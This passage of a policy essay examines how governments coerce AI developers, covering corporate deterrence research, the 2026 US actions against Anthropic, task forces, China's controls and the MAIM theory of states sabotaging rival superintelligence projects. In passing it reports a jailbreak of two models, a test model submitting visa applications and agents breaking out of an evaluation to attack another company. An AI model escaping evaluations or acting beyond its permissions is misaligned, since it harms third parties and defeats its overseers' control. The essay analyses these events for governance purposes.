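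CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention practices, rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective" based on the 2014 report. That seems too harsh. The rating omits the combined measures and the eight favourable results for regulatory policy, and the interval for punitive sanctions is consistent with a modest benefit. The criminologist John Braithwaite gives a more favourable reading in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), a reply to the 2016 article. He finds the article's conclusions credible within the limits of the data and emphasises inspections, which make detection more likely. But the original team later warned against relying too much on pooled results in this field. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data to show the problems of pooling studies when researchers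 do not agree on what corporate crime is.

Inspections may matter because people respond to how likely they think punishment is. *How to Punish a Corporation*, an article on behavioural research, reports that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chance of being caught, though that finding comes from street and violent crime. If executives make the same mistake, a fine that satisfies Becker's condition could still fail to deter them.

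These studies covered offences such as pollution, price-fixing and unsafe workplaces, for which fines are often smaller than the harm. None concerned frontier AI, so they provide little evidence of how a developer would respond to a near-certain suspension of its main product. They do give a government reason to inspect developers regularly and to have several responses available instead of relying on one large fine.

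### Who decides and who pays

Nuclear deterrence theory usually treats each state as a single actor that fears destruction above almost everything else. A company fits that description poorly. Its shareholders, directors, executives and researchers want different things and stand to lose different amounts. When a company goes bankrupt, nobody dies, its investors still own other shares, its researchers can find new jobs within weeks, and a buyer may acquire its models and continue its work. On this view, a threat to destroy a company is much weaker than a threat to destroy a country.

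The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. States, like companies, are made up of many actors, and economic sanctions often hurt people who had no part in the decision. Founders do fear the ruin of their companies, because they would lose their wealth and the project they have given their careers to. A threat also doesn't have to be one of destruction. In the worked example in the previous section, a three-day suspension that was sure to be imposed was enough to cancel the gain from launching a month early.

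Control over model releases may also be more concentrated than the objection assumes. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of Altman and Amodei, who each make consequential decisions about releasing models. Gibbons intends this as a warning about concentrated power, but if one person makes the decision, a government also knows whom to threaten.

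A fine on the company may barely affect the executive who decides to launch early. That executive can collect the bonus and leave before the regulator finishes its case, while the shareholders pay. A law could instead fine executives who approve an unlawful release, ban them from running companies or send them to prison. It would also have to stop employers and insurers from paying the personal fines. Prison also deters people whose assets could never cover the harm.

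The evidence that punishing individuals deters offending is weak. Simpson and colleagues pooled 11 correlations between punitive sanctions and offending by individuals and found an average of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average for combined measures was 0.10, from five results. Their analysis included surveys about imagined situations, so it is not a good test of how a chief executive would react to the threat of prison.

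Executive liability could also make safety worse if it depended on what the executive knew, because executives would then have a reason not to ask. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, identify the same danger in laws that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, since developers would avoid looking for them. A duty to run the tests and report the results would avoid this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing, a requirement to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. That would also give a regulator a named person to hold responsible.

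### Rules for the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should apply to certain kinds of companies rather than certain kinds of models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

They favour this because model-based rules easily become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly below the threshold. A developer can escape a threat tied to one sort of model by building another, but it cannot easily escape a threat that applies to any company spending $1 billion a year on AI.

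Company-wide rules also cover conduct that a threat against release would not. A regulator could require regular reports on new capabilities in every model the company is training or using internally, and could check whether the company protects its research secrets and screens its staff. These reports and checks would make threats against training and internal use more credible, because outsiders could detect a breach.

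A developer might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several companies, or shield its assets by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to the first tactic that American courts and regulators can already look past such arrangements. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, and banking regulators treat companies under common control as one. There are also so few frontier developers that attempts at evasion should be obvious. Piercing the veil would also help against the thinly funded subsidiary, though courts do it only in some cases.

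The main weakness of these rules is that they miss smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would leave out many of the companies whose models pose that risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer.

### Nationalisation

A government that owned a developer could order it to wait without threatening anyone. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move toward ownership gradually. Mandatory reporting and testing would come first, then a requirement for government permission for certain training runs and releases, and then classified work with priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a model with dangerous new abilities, a large training run that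 officials discovered too late, and a Chinese breakthrough.

The case for nationalisation starts with the power a few executives now hold. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left to oligarchs. Nationalisation would also remove several of the problems above, because a public developer would have no shareholders to protect. If the government owned every American developer, they would have no reason to race one another for customers, though they could still race against Chinese developers.

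Ball opposes nationalisation because he expects it to slow AI's spread through the economy. He doubts that a government project could employ the foreign researchers that developers rely on, or that taxpayers would accept spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control. Seizing a developer would also raise constitutional questions and compensation disputes that could take a long time to settle, according to The Cairo Review.

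Even China, which has far more power over its companies, has reasons not to nationalise them. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised Chinese developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind, so Beijing prefers to steer private companies through procurement, licensing and access to computing. Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion helps explain why. A government can seize chips and model weights by force, but it needs the researchers' cooperation to build the next model. If the aim is only to stop development, losing them matters less, unless they join a rival abroad.

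A government can also take a stake in a company. Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give the US government 5 per cent of their shares (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might" and defended the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel as a deal made for the country (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). That investment gave the government about 9.9 per cent of Intel and no board seat.

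A stake like that could weaken the government's threats. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is reportedly seeking, 5 per cent would be worth $70 billion. If a suspension cut the company's value by a tenth, the public would lose $7 billion. That is small compared with the federal budget, but officials who had promised Americans a share of AI's profits would have to explain the loss. Without a board seat, the stake would also give them no new power over what the company releases.

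## Whether a government would carry out its threats against its own AI companies

A government that buys a developer's models or owns part of the company has reasons not to punish it. Developers know this, so they have to judge whether an official's threat is serious. In 2026 the American government gave them a good deal of evidence. It punished Anthropic in March and again in June, and in October a senior Pentagon official threatened any AI company that did not cooperate.

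### What makes a threat believable

A threat is easier to believe if the government has the legal power to carry it out, can bear the cost, has acted before and has committed itself in public. A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Suppose a developer has defied an order. Let *b* be what the government would gain by punishing it, *c* what the punishment would cost the government, and *a* the political price of backing down. Punishing leaves the government with *b* − *c* and backing down leaves it with −*a*, so it punishes if

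*b* + *a* > *c*

If shutting down a model would bring the government a benefit (*b*) of 4 and a loss (*c*) of 6, a threat to do so is a bluff. If the president has also promised in public to do it and would lose 3 by breaking the promise, he will go through with it, because 4 plus 3 is more than 6. Weak legal power lowers *b*, because a court may cancel the punishment. A record of acting matters because developers cannot see *b* and *c* directly and have to infer them from what the government has done.

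The political scientist James Fearon called this use of public promises "tying hands" in a 1997 article on how states signal their intentions. He called the other kind of signal "sinking costs", which means spending money in advance on something only a government that cared about the issue would buy. States mobilise troops, for example, and a regulator might hire two hundred people to test models. The money is spent whether or not the regulator later punishes anyone, so it does not change that decision, but developers can infer from it that *b* is probably high.

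In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely, because a leader who has promised to fight may have to. A government that has promised to shut down a model may also have to carry out a shutdown it no longer wants. Fearon's leaders fear voters who punish them for backing down, but it is less clear that voters would notice a broken threat against an AI company.

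Assurance matters as much as credibility, and Becker's condition can be extended to show why. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if the developer defies the government, and *r* the chance of punishment even if it complies. Defiance brings the gain *G* and an expected loss of *pF*, while compliance brings an expected loss of *rF*. The developer complies only if

(*p* − *r*)*F* > *G*

Cutting *r* by a tenth therefore helps exactly as much as raising *p* by a tenth. The developer in the earlier worked example gained $575 million by launching 30 days early and lost $192 million for each day that the regulator suspended its products. If the chance of suspension for defiance is one half, the suspension has to last this long:

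| Chance of suspension despite complying | Suspension needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 days |
| 0.1 | 7.5 days |
| 0.3 | 15 days |
| 0.4 | 30 days |
| 0.5 | No length is enough |

The last row is the case Schelling warned about, in which the target is as likely to suffer if it obeys.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing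 on supply chain label*.

The two sides did not settle. On 3 March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The designation let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Hegseth claimed a wider effect, announcing that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department at all (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

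This was compellence, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits it already had. Unlike a fine for unsafe release, it aimed to make a developer restrict its models less. The lost contract was small, equal to about one day's revenue for the developer in the worked example. The greater danger for Anthropic was that contractors across the defence industry would stop using Claude.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results on the same facts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one of the laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The judge also permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing that designation. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge called the Pentagon's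 action "unlawful retaliation".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority decided manipulation need not be malicious. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and so could limit what the military did with it. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the second law also requires malicious intent.

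The courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court found "no causal connection" with its speech and blamed the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The disagreement matters for assurance because a developer can stay safe by accepting the Pentagon's contract terms if the appeals court is right, but may still be punished for speaking publicly if the California judge is right.

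The appeals court excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the law's notice procedures, partly because the Iran War began within days of the dispute. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep ordering contractors to remove Claude.

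The designation has so far failed as compellence, since Anthropic has gone to court instead of dropping its two limits. The Pentagon may also have given up its leverage. It set 30 September as its deadline for ending all activity involving Anthropic, and once it has removed a supplier, it has little business left to withhold. Michael has since said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon is not up for discussion. If he means it, Anthropic would gain nothing from the Pentagon by dropping its limits now.

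Other developers may still have learned from the case. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in the National Law Review, points out that the government can now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A developer that wants government work now has a reason to promise fewer limits on how customers use its models, including limits it considers necessary for safety.

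### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration had no licensing system for AI models when it took two of them off the market. Its June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerned early government access to new models, and Rasser cites it as an example of the administration's opposition to AI regulation. Tam writes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements, including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. Developers therefore had little warning of the removals.

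Amazon security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. About a day later, on 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

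Officials had first tried to persuade the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Michael later gave a slightly different account, in which Anthropic refused to pull back a model it had already released, and export controls followed within two hours. In either case, the order was compellence, because both models were in use when it arrived.

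The two models went offline the same day and stayed offline for 18 days. The official who spoke to Axios said that Fable had to remain locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks, so the shutdown lasted about as long as officials wanted. Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, returned to the public on 30 June. According to a column in the Business Standard, Mythos 5 stayed restricted to selected partners, who had to accept much stricter terms of use.

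The government had failed to make Anthropic comply in March, and the difference probably lies in what it demanded and how it could punish refusal. Anthropic could obey the June order in hours and reverse the change later. Dropping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as the government demanded in March, would have meant abandoning a public principle with no sign that it could later restore it. Defying the Pentagon was also lawful, though it lost the company business, whereas wilfully violating export controls is a crime for which executives could face up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

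The government's legal authority was less certain than Anthropic's obedience suggests. Officials relied on deemed-export rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis which points out that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on American servers. Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every legal authority the government could claim. But a court could hardly have settled the question in the week before Fable 5 returned. A threat that rests on doubtful law can still work if obeying for a few weeks would harm the company less than challenging the order in court and losing.

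The order was also unusually broad because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as release. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and barring them from a new model would disrupt work on its successor even if the company never planned to sell the new model.

The shutdown also hurt the government's own interests, which makes it better evidence of resolve. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that it risked wasting a brief chance to strengthen American networks. He puts China's leading models about three to eight months behind the best American ones, so defenders have limited time to find weaknesses before Chinese hackers have similar tools. He also reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used the episode to warn G7 leaders about relying on American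 models. The credibility in Ferren's title is America's reliability as a supplier. Cutting off customers without warning damaged that reliability, but it also made the government's threats against developers more believable.

The clearest lesson for other developers was to take informal government requests seriously. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Any developer that received such a request after 12 June knew that Anthropic had refused one and then faced export controls. OpenAI may have had its own security reasons for the staged launch, so this does not prove that it acted out of fear.

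### Michael's threat and the two task forces

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair responsible for relations with the developers and for a system through which they report incidents.

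Michael soon told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He mentioned other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department, and cited the June order as proof that the administration would act (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). "I think you can count on this administration, this president to act with urgency," he said.

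Michael's threat was deterrence, because he named no company that had to change course at once. It was also a mild attempt at tying hands, since doing nothing in the next crisis would embarrass the administration after a public promise to act with urgency. But Michael promised action only if there was "a real issue", and the administration can decide that almost any incident doesn't qualify. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* described what he was forbidding as failure to cooperate with the government, which is just as vague. A developer could break that rule by keeping a limit the Pentagon dislikes, by launching too early or by reporting a hack too late.

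The Force's leaders have been somewhat more specific, warning AI companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, but that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

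On 4 November Michael said that within "the next week or two" the Force would publish a list of the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The list does not appear to have come out in November. It would have helped with assurance, since developers would at least have known which rules officials meant to enforce. Michael also said that without a framework, Congress might write a law that "could kill the industry". The remark slightly weakens his threat, because an official who fears that outcome may hesitate to order a long shutdown.

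The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. The group coordinates criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI, recommends enforcement priorities and is to develop guidance on prosecutions and on how companies comply with the law. Much of its work concerns people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and criminal organisations, rather than developers that release dangerous models. The National Law Review says the task force's impact remains to be seen. It also says the new duty to notify the task force about AI cases will probably slow investigations, which would make developers less likely to be punished.

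Neither task force appears to have punished a developer by the end of November. The government tightened export controls that month, but the new rule concerned chips sent to five countries, chips that Chinese companies rent, and chip manufacturing abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. The rule did not carry out Michael's threat against American developers. Developers may have gone unpunished because the threat worked, or because none of them tested it.

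### Did the government become more credible or just less predictable?

The main evidence that these actions made later threats credible comes from June. Before then, developers could reasonably doubt that an administration opposed to AI regulation would switch off a leading American model. It did so in about a day, on uncertain legal grounds and despite some harm to American cybersecurity. Developers learned that *b* can exceed *c* for a shutdown of a few weeks, but they learned much less about a six-month shutdown, which would harm the government far more. The appeals court's ruling also made later threats more credible, because it suggested that judges would defer to officials who cite national security.

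This evidence would be stronger if the government had treated another company the same way. Both punishments targeted Anthropic, which senior officials had been fighting for months. Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. If officials acted out of dislike, a developer on good terms with the White House has little to fear. Officials concerned about safety would have issued the same order, so we cannot infer their motive from the order alone. Rasser says some people would call the order retaliation, though his own argument does not depend on that.

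In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the attack. An investigation is much milder than the export order Anthropic received over a jailbreak. However, an export order stops people from using a released model, so it would have done little about an attack that had already ended. The difference in treatment supports the suspicion of favouritism but does not prove it.

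Arbitrary use of these powers raises *r*, the chance that a developer is punished despite complying. In March the government objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, and in June that it had not restricted access enough. These objections are compatible, because the first concerned what soldiers may do and the second concerned hackers, but a developer could not have learned from the first dispute how to avoid the second. Transformer calls this the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted after the release, without formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger.

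Anthropic obeyed the order in June, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. A government that wanted only to hurt the company could have kept the order in force. The episode therefore gave developers some assurance that obeying an order ends the punishment, but very little that they can avoid an order in the first place. A developer that trusts only the first assurance will obey once an order arrives, but it has less reason to spend money on safety beforehand because it cannot tell whether the spending would protect it.

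### Free speech and due process

The Cato Institute objects that officials can force a model off the market without publishing their reasons or meeting a set threshold, which leaves the company no way to appeal. People also use AI to write, argue and inform themselves, which the First Amendment protects. A president could therefore call a model dangerous when his real complaint was that it was "too woke" or spread what he considered misinformation. This concern has some basis, since the Federal Trade Commission also intends to act against AI companies whose models show ideological bias if it decides that the bias deceives customers.

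Cato also says Michael's threat may be jawboning, in which officials threaten a private company with punishment to get it to agree to something voluntarily. A developer may sign a voluntary commitment, such as the White House accord of September, because it fears export controls if it refuses. Jawboning may achieve what a law would, but courts have no written order to review and the public cannot tell what the company has agreed to under pressure.

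Cato goes too far in saying that companies have no recourse. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in California. But that victory took almost six months, and a remedy that late does not help a company much if its customers have already moved to other suppliers. And if a court defers to the government whenever it cites urgency, as the appeals court did, the right to challenge an emergency order may be weakest when the government uses its strongest powers.

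These objections also bear on whether coercion works. A free-speech rule that stops officials from punishing a company for its opinions lowers *r* without lowering *p*. Publishing the reasons for a punishment does the same, because other developers can see what the punished company did and avoid doing it. Requiring a hearing before every shutdown would keep a dangerous model available until the hearing. A law could instead let officials act first and give the company a hearing within days.

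### Graduated powers

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with a standard process for evaluating models and new legal authority for emergency remedies. The remedies would be proportionate to the danger, giving officials options between ignoring a problem and shutting a model down. The same process would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta. He also proposes funding the agency properly, guarding it against capture by industry and eventually having allies recognize its findings.

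Milder powers can make threats more believable because using them does the government less harm. Such powers could let officials order a developer to disable a single hacking feature, limit a model to vetted customers or stop adding new customers. In the earlier illustration, a shutdown brought the government a benefit of 4 and a harm of 6, so nobody would believe the threat without a public promise behind it. If limiting the model to vetted customers brought a benefit of 3 and a harm of only 1, officials would do it without any promise. Mythos 5 returned on terms that closely resemble this limit. With Rasser's powers, the government might have started with such a limit and left Fable 5 running while it checked Amazon's claim.

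Critics usually object that the industry would capture such an agency or that the president would use it against his enemies. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement already has both problems. In June, the government acted within a day on one technology company's claim about another's product, and it is still unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. An agency with its own testers could at least have tried to reproduce the jailbreak.

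That is a good argument for independent testing, but a weaker one for trusting the agency with broad powers. A punishment that has few drawbacks for the government is also easier to abuse. An administration that would hesitate to shut down a popular model might readily limit its customers for months. Graduated powers therefore need the protections that Cato wants, especially published reasons and a narrow definition of danger. The limits on California's proposed emergency power are a step toward such protections. Several bills in Congress would create powers to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Tam, but none has become law.

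### China's controls over its own companies

China's government already assesses generative AI services before they open to the public, so it relies less on sudden orders after a launch. It also controls who may own AI companies. Beijing stopped Meta's $2 billion bid for the Chinese startup Manus and ordered Moonshot AI, another developer, to get official approval before taking foreign venture capital, according to the Business Standard column.

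Beijing may soon restrict the models themselves. Its commerce ministry reportedly met large technology companies to discuss whether and how to ban exports of their best models. Chinese legal scholars have also worked on a possible law that would let the government confine frontier models to the domestic market or withhold them from the public. The column suggests that China may have real security concerns, because such limits would hurt its strategy of spreading cheap models abroad, but notes that governments have often used security to justify economic nationalism.

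A Chinese developer has little reason to doubt these threats. The state must approve its product and its foreign investors, and the developer would have a poor chance of beating the state in court. An American developer can sue, lobby and wait for the next election, all of which lower *p*. But requiring approval before launch also gives companies some assurance, because they know when they must ask and can change a model before customers depend on it. Anthropic had no such procedure to follow in June. The Chinese system offers weaker protection after approval, since companies cannot count on an independent judge to restore permission that officials withdraw for political reasons.

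## Deterrence by mutual sabotage between states

The American and Chinese governments can each block the launch of a domestic AI model or take it off the market, but neither can license or fine the other country's developers. If the American government feared what a Chinese developer was about to build, it would have to pressure the Chinese state or interfere with the project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that powerful states will threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, and that these threats will restrain all of those states. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI.

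### The argument

MAIM concerns superintelligence, which Hendrycks and his co-authors define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly.
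2. Rivals will recognise the danger while they still have time to act.
3. They have the means to disable the project.
4. The state that hosts the project knows all this.
5. That state therefore expects to lose the project before it pays off, and holds back.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the first premise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the greatest advantage would be how fast a superintelligence could produce new weapons, more than any single weapon. A missile shield good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, for instance, would end the balance that MAD depends on. Other states could not rely on a promise never to use such power, because they could not enforce it afterwards. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists as a reason for doubt that nuclear states can cut their launch systems off from outside networks. Even a superintelligence might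 therefore fail to disable a few dozen warheads, which would be enough to retaliate.

The third premise depends on how vulnerable AI development is today. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily bury them. Security at most developers is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take a long time and slow it down relative to its competitors.

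### Why intelligence recursion is the act to deter

A threat to sabotage "dangerous AI" would be too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. Hendrycks and his co-authors single out an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. A developer could start one internally, without releasing anything.

Hendrycks gave an example in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He guessed that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. With an AI that could do their job, the company could run 100,000 copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Progress would not speed up as much, because experiments take time and use scarce computing power. But a much smaller acceleration might still turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival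 could close. Hendrycks and Khoja use this point to answer critics who say that the United States and China are too close in the AI race for either to gain a decisive advantage.

A recursion also makes the developer more likely to lose control, because people would barely supervise the work. Even the developer state's allies would have reason to object. A recursion could therefore lead to both dangers in the first premise.

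This redline would not apply to most AI, including the AI-assisted research that developers do now. Hendrycks also doubts that superpowers would sabotage each other over a model that could help make biological weapons, since both would rather keep such a model from terrorists. He expects them to worry more about a model that could find nuclear submarines, because it would threaten their ability to retaliate.

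According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections suggest that a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the recursion is about the last point at which anyone could react.

### The escalation ladder

A state that suspects a rival of starting a recursion has several options short of war, which Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange as an escalation ladder. The first is espionage, which does no damage but shows the state what it would have to disrupt. Covert sabotage comes next, and the project's engineers may mistake it for a bug. An overt cyberattack also disrupts the project, but it lets the developer state know that someone objects. Physical strikes on data centres are the next step, though Hendrycks thinks they would be unnecessary. The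 last step is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens things unrelated to AI. Delaney's version of the ladder ends with nuclear weapons, though he considers the severe steps far less likely than the mild ones.

Starting with milder attacks gives the target a chance to back down before anything worse happens. MIRI adds that a state may have to try them to find out whether they are enough.

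Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An attack that secretly ruins a training run is brute force, because it stops the work whatever the developer state decides. It becomes coercion only if that state realises the failure was sabotage and expects more. A state that hides its attack well enough to avoid a diplomatic crisis may therefore fail to influence the developer state's decisions.

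### Measures to maintain the standoff

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that MAIM can arise without a treaty but must be maintained. They want rivals to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to general readers, also urges the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattacks, which would give it less need to bomb a rival's project.

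They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. The idea comes from "city avoidance", a nuclear policy of aiming at the other side's military bases instead of its cities. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that disabling a power plant beside a data centre would cause much more anger if the plant also supplied a city.

States could also reach an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which can make MAD less stable. Similarly, if one state began to bury its data centres, its rival might suspect a bid for superintelligence and attack before the work was finished. Protection against hacking could be dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage,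 rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

One weakness of the comparison with the ABM Treaty is that satellites can photograph a missile-defence site, whereas a developer can improve its computer security without outsiders noticing. Developers also have good reasons to improve security that are unrelated to racing, such as preventing criminals from stealing their models.

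Inspections would help states distinguish a data centre running a recursion from one that serves customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check for military preparations. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine code at a developer's site and report only whether the developer was breaking the rules, which would protect its secrets. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand such access. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is weak until the state making it can see what its rival is doing.

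Inspections also provide assurance. A state that gives up a recursion gains little if its rival does not believe it has done so and attacks anyway. But agreements of this kind can be short-lived. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and from Open Skies in 2020.

The last measure is to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, since threats do little to deter a group that doesn't care whether it survives. Hendrycks says these chips cost $30,000 or more each and thinks sellers should know where the chips end up. He expects the United States and China to cooperate, because neither benefits if terrorists can build dangerous models.

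### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that the two differ in many ways. The main differences are these:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When the threatener acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Main targets | Cities and military forces | AI projects |
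| What acting achieves if deterrence fails | Revenge | It may still stop the project |
| Does the victim need to know who acted? | Yes, in order to strike back | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its population | Its data centres |
| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states agree on something more stable |

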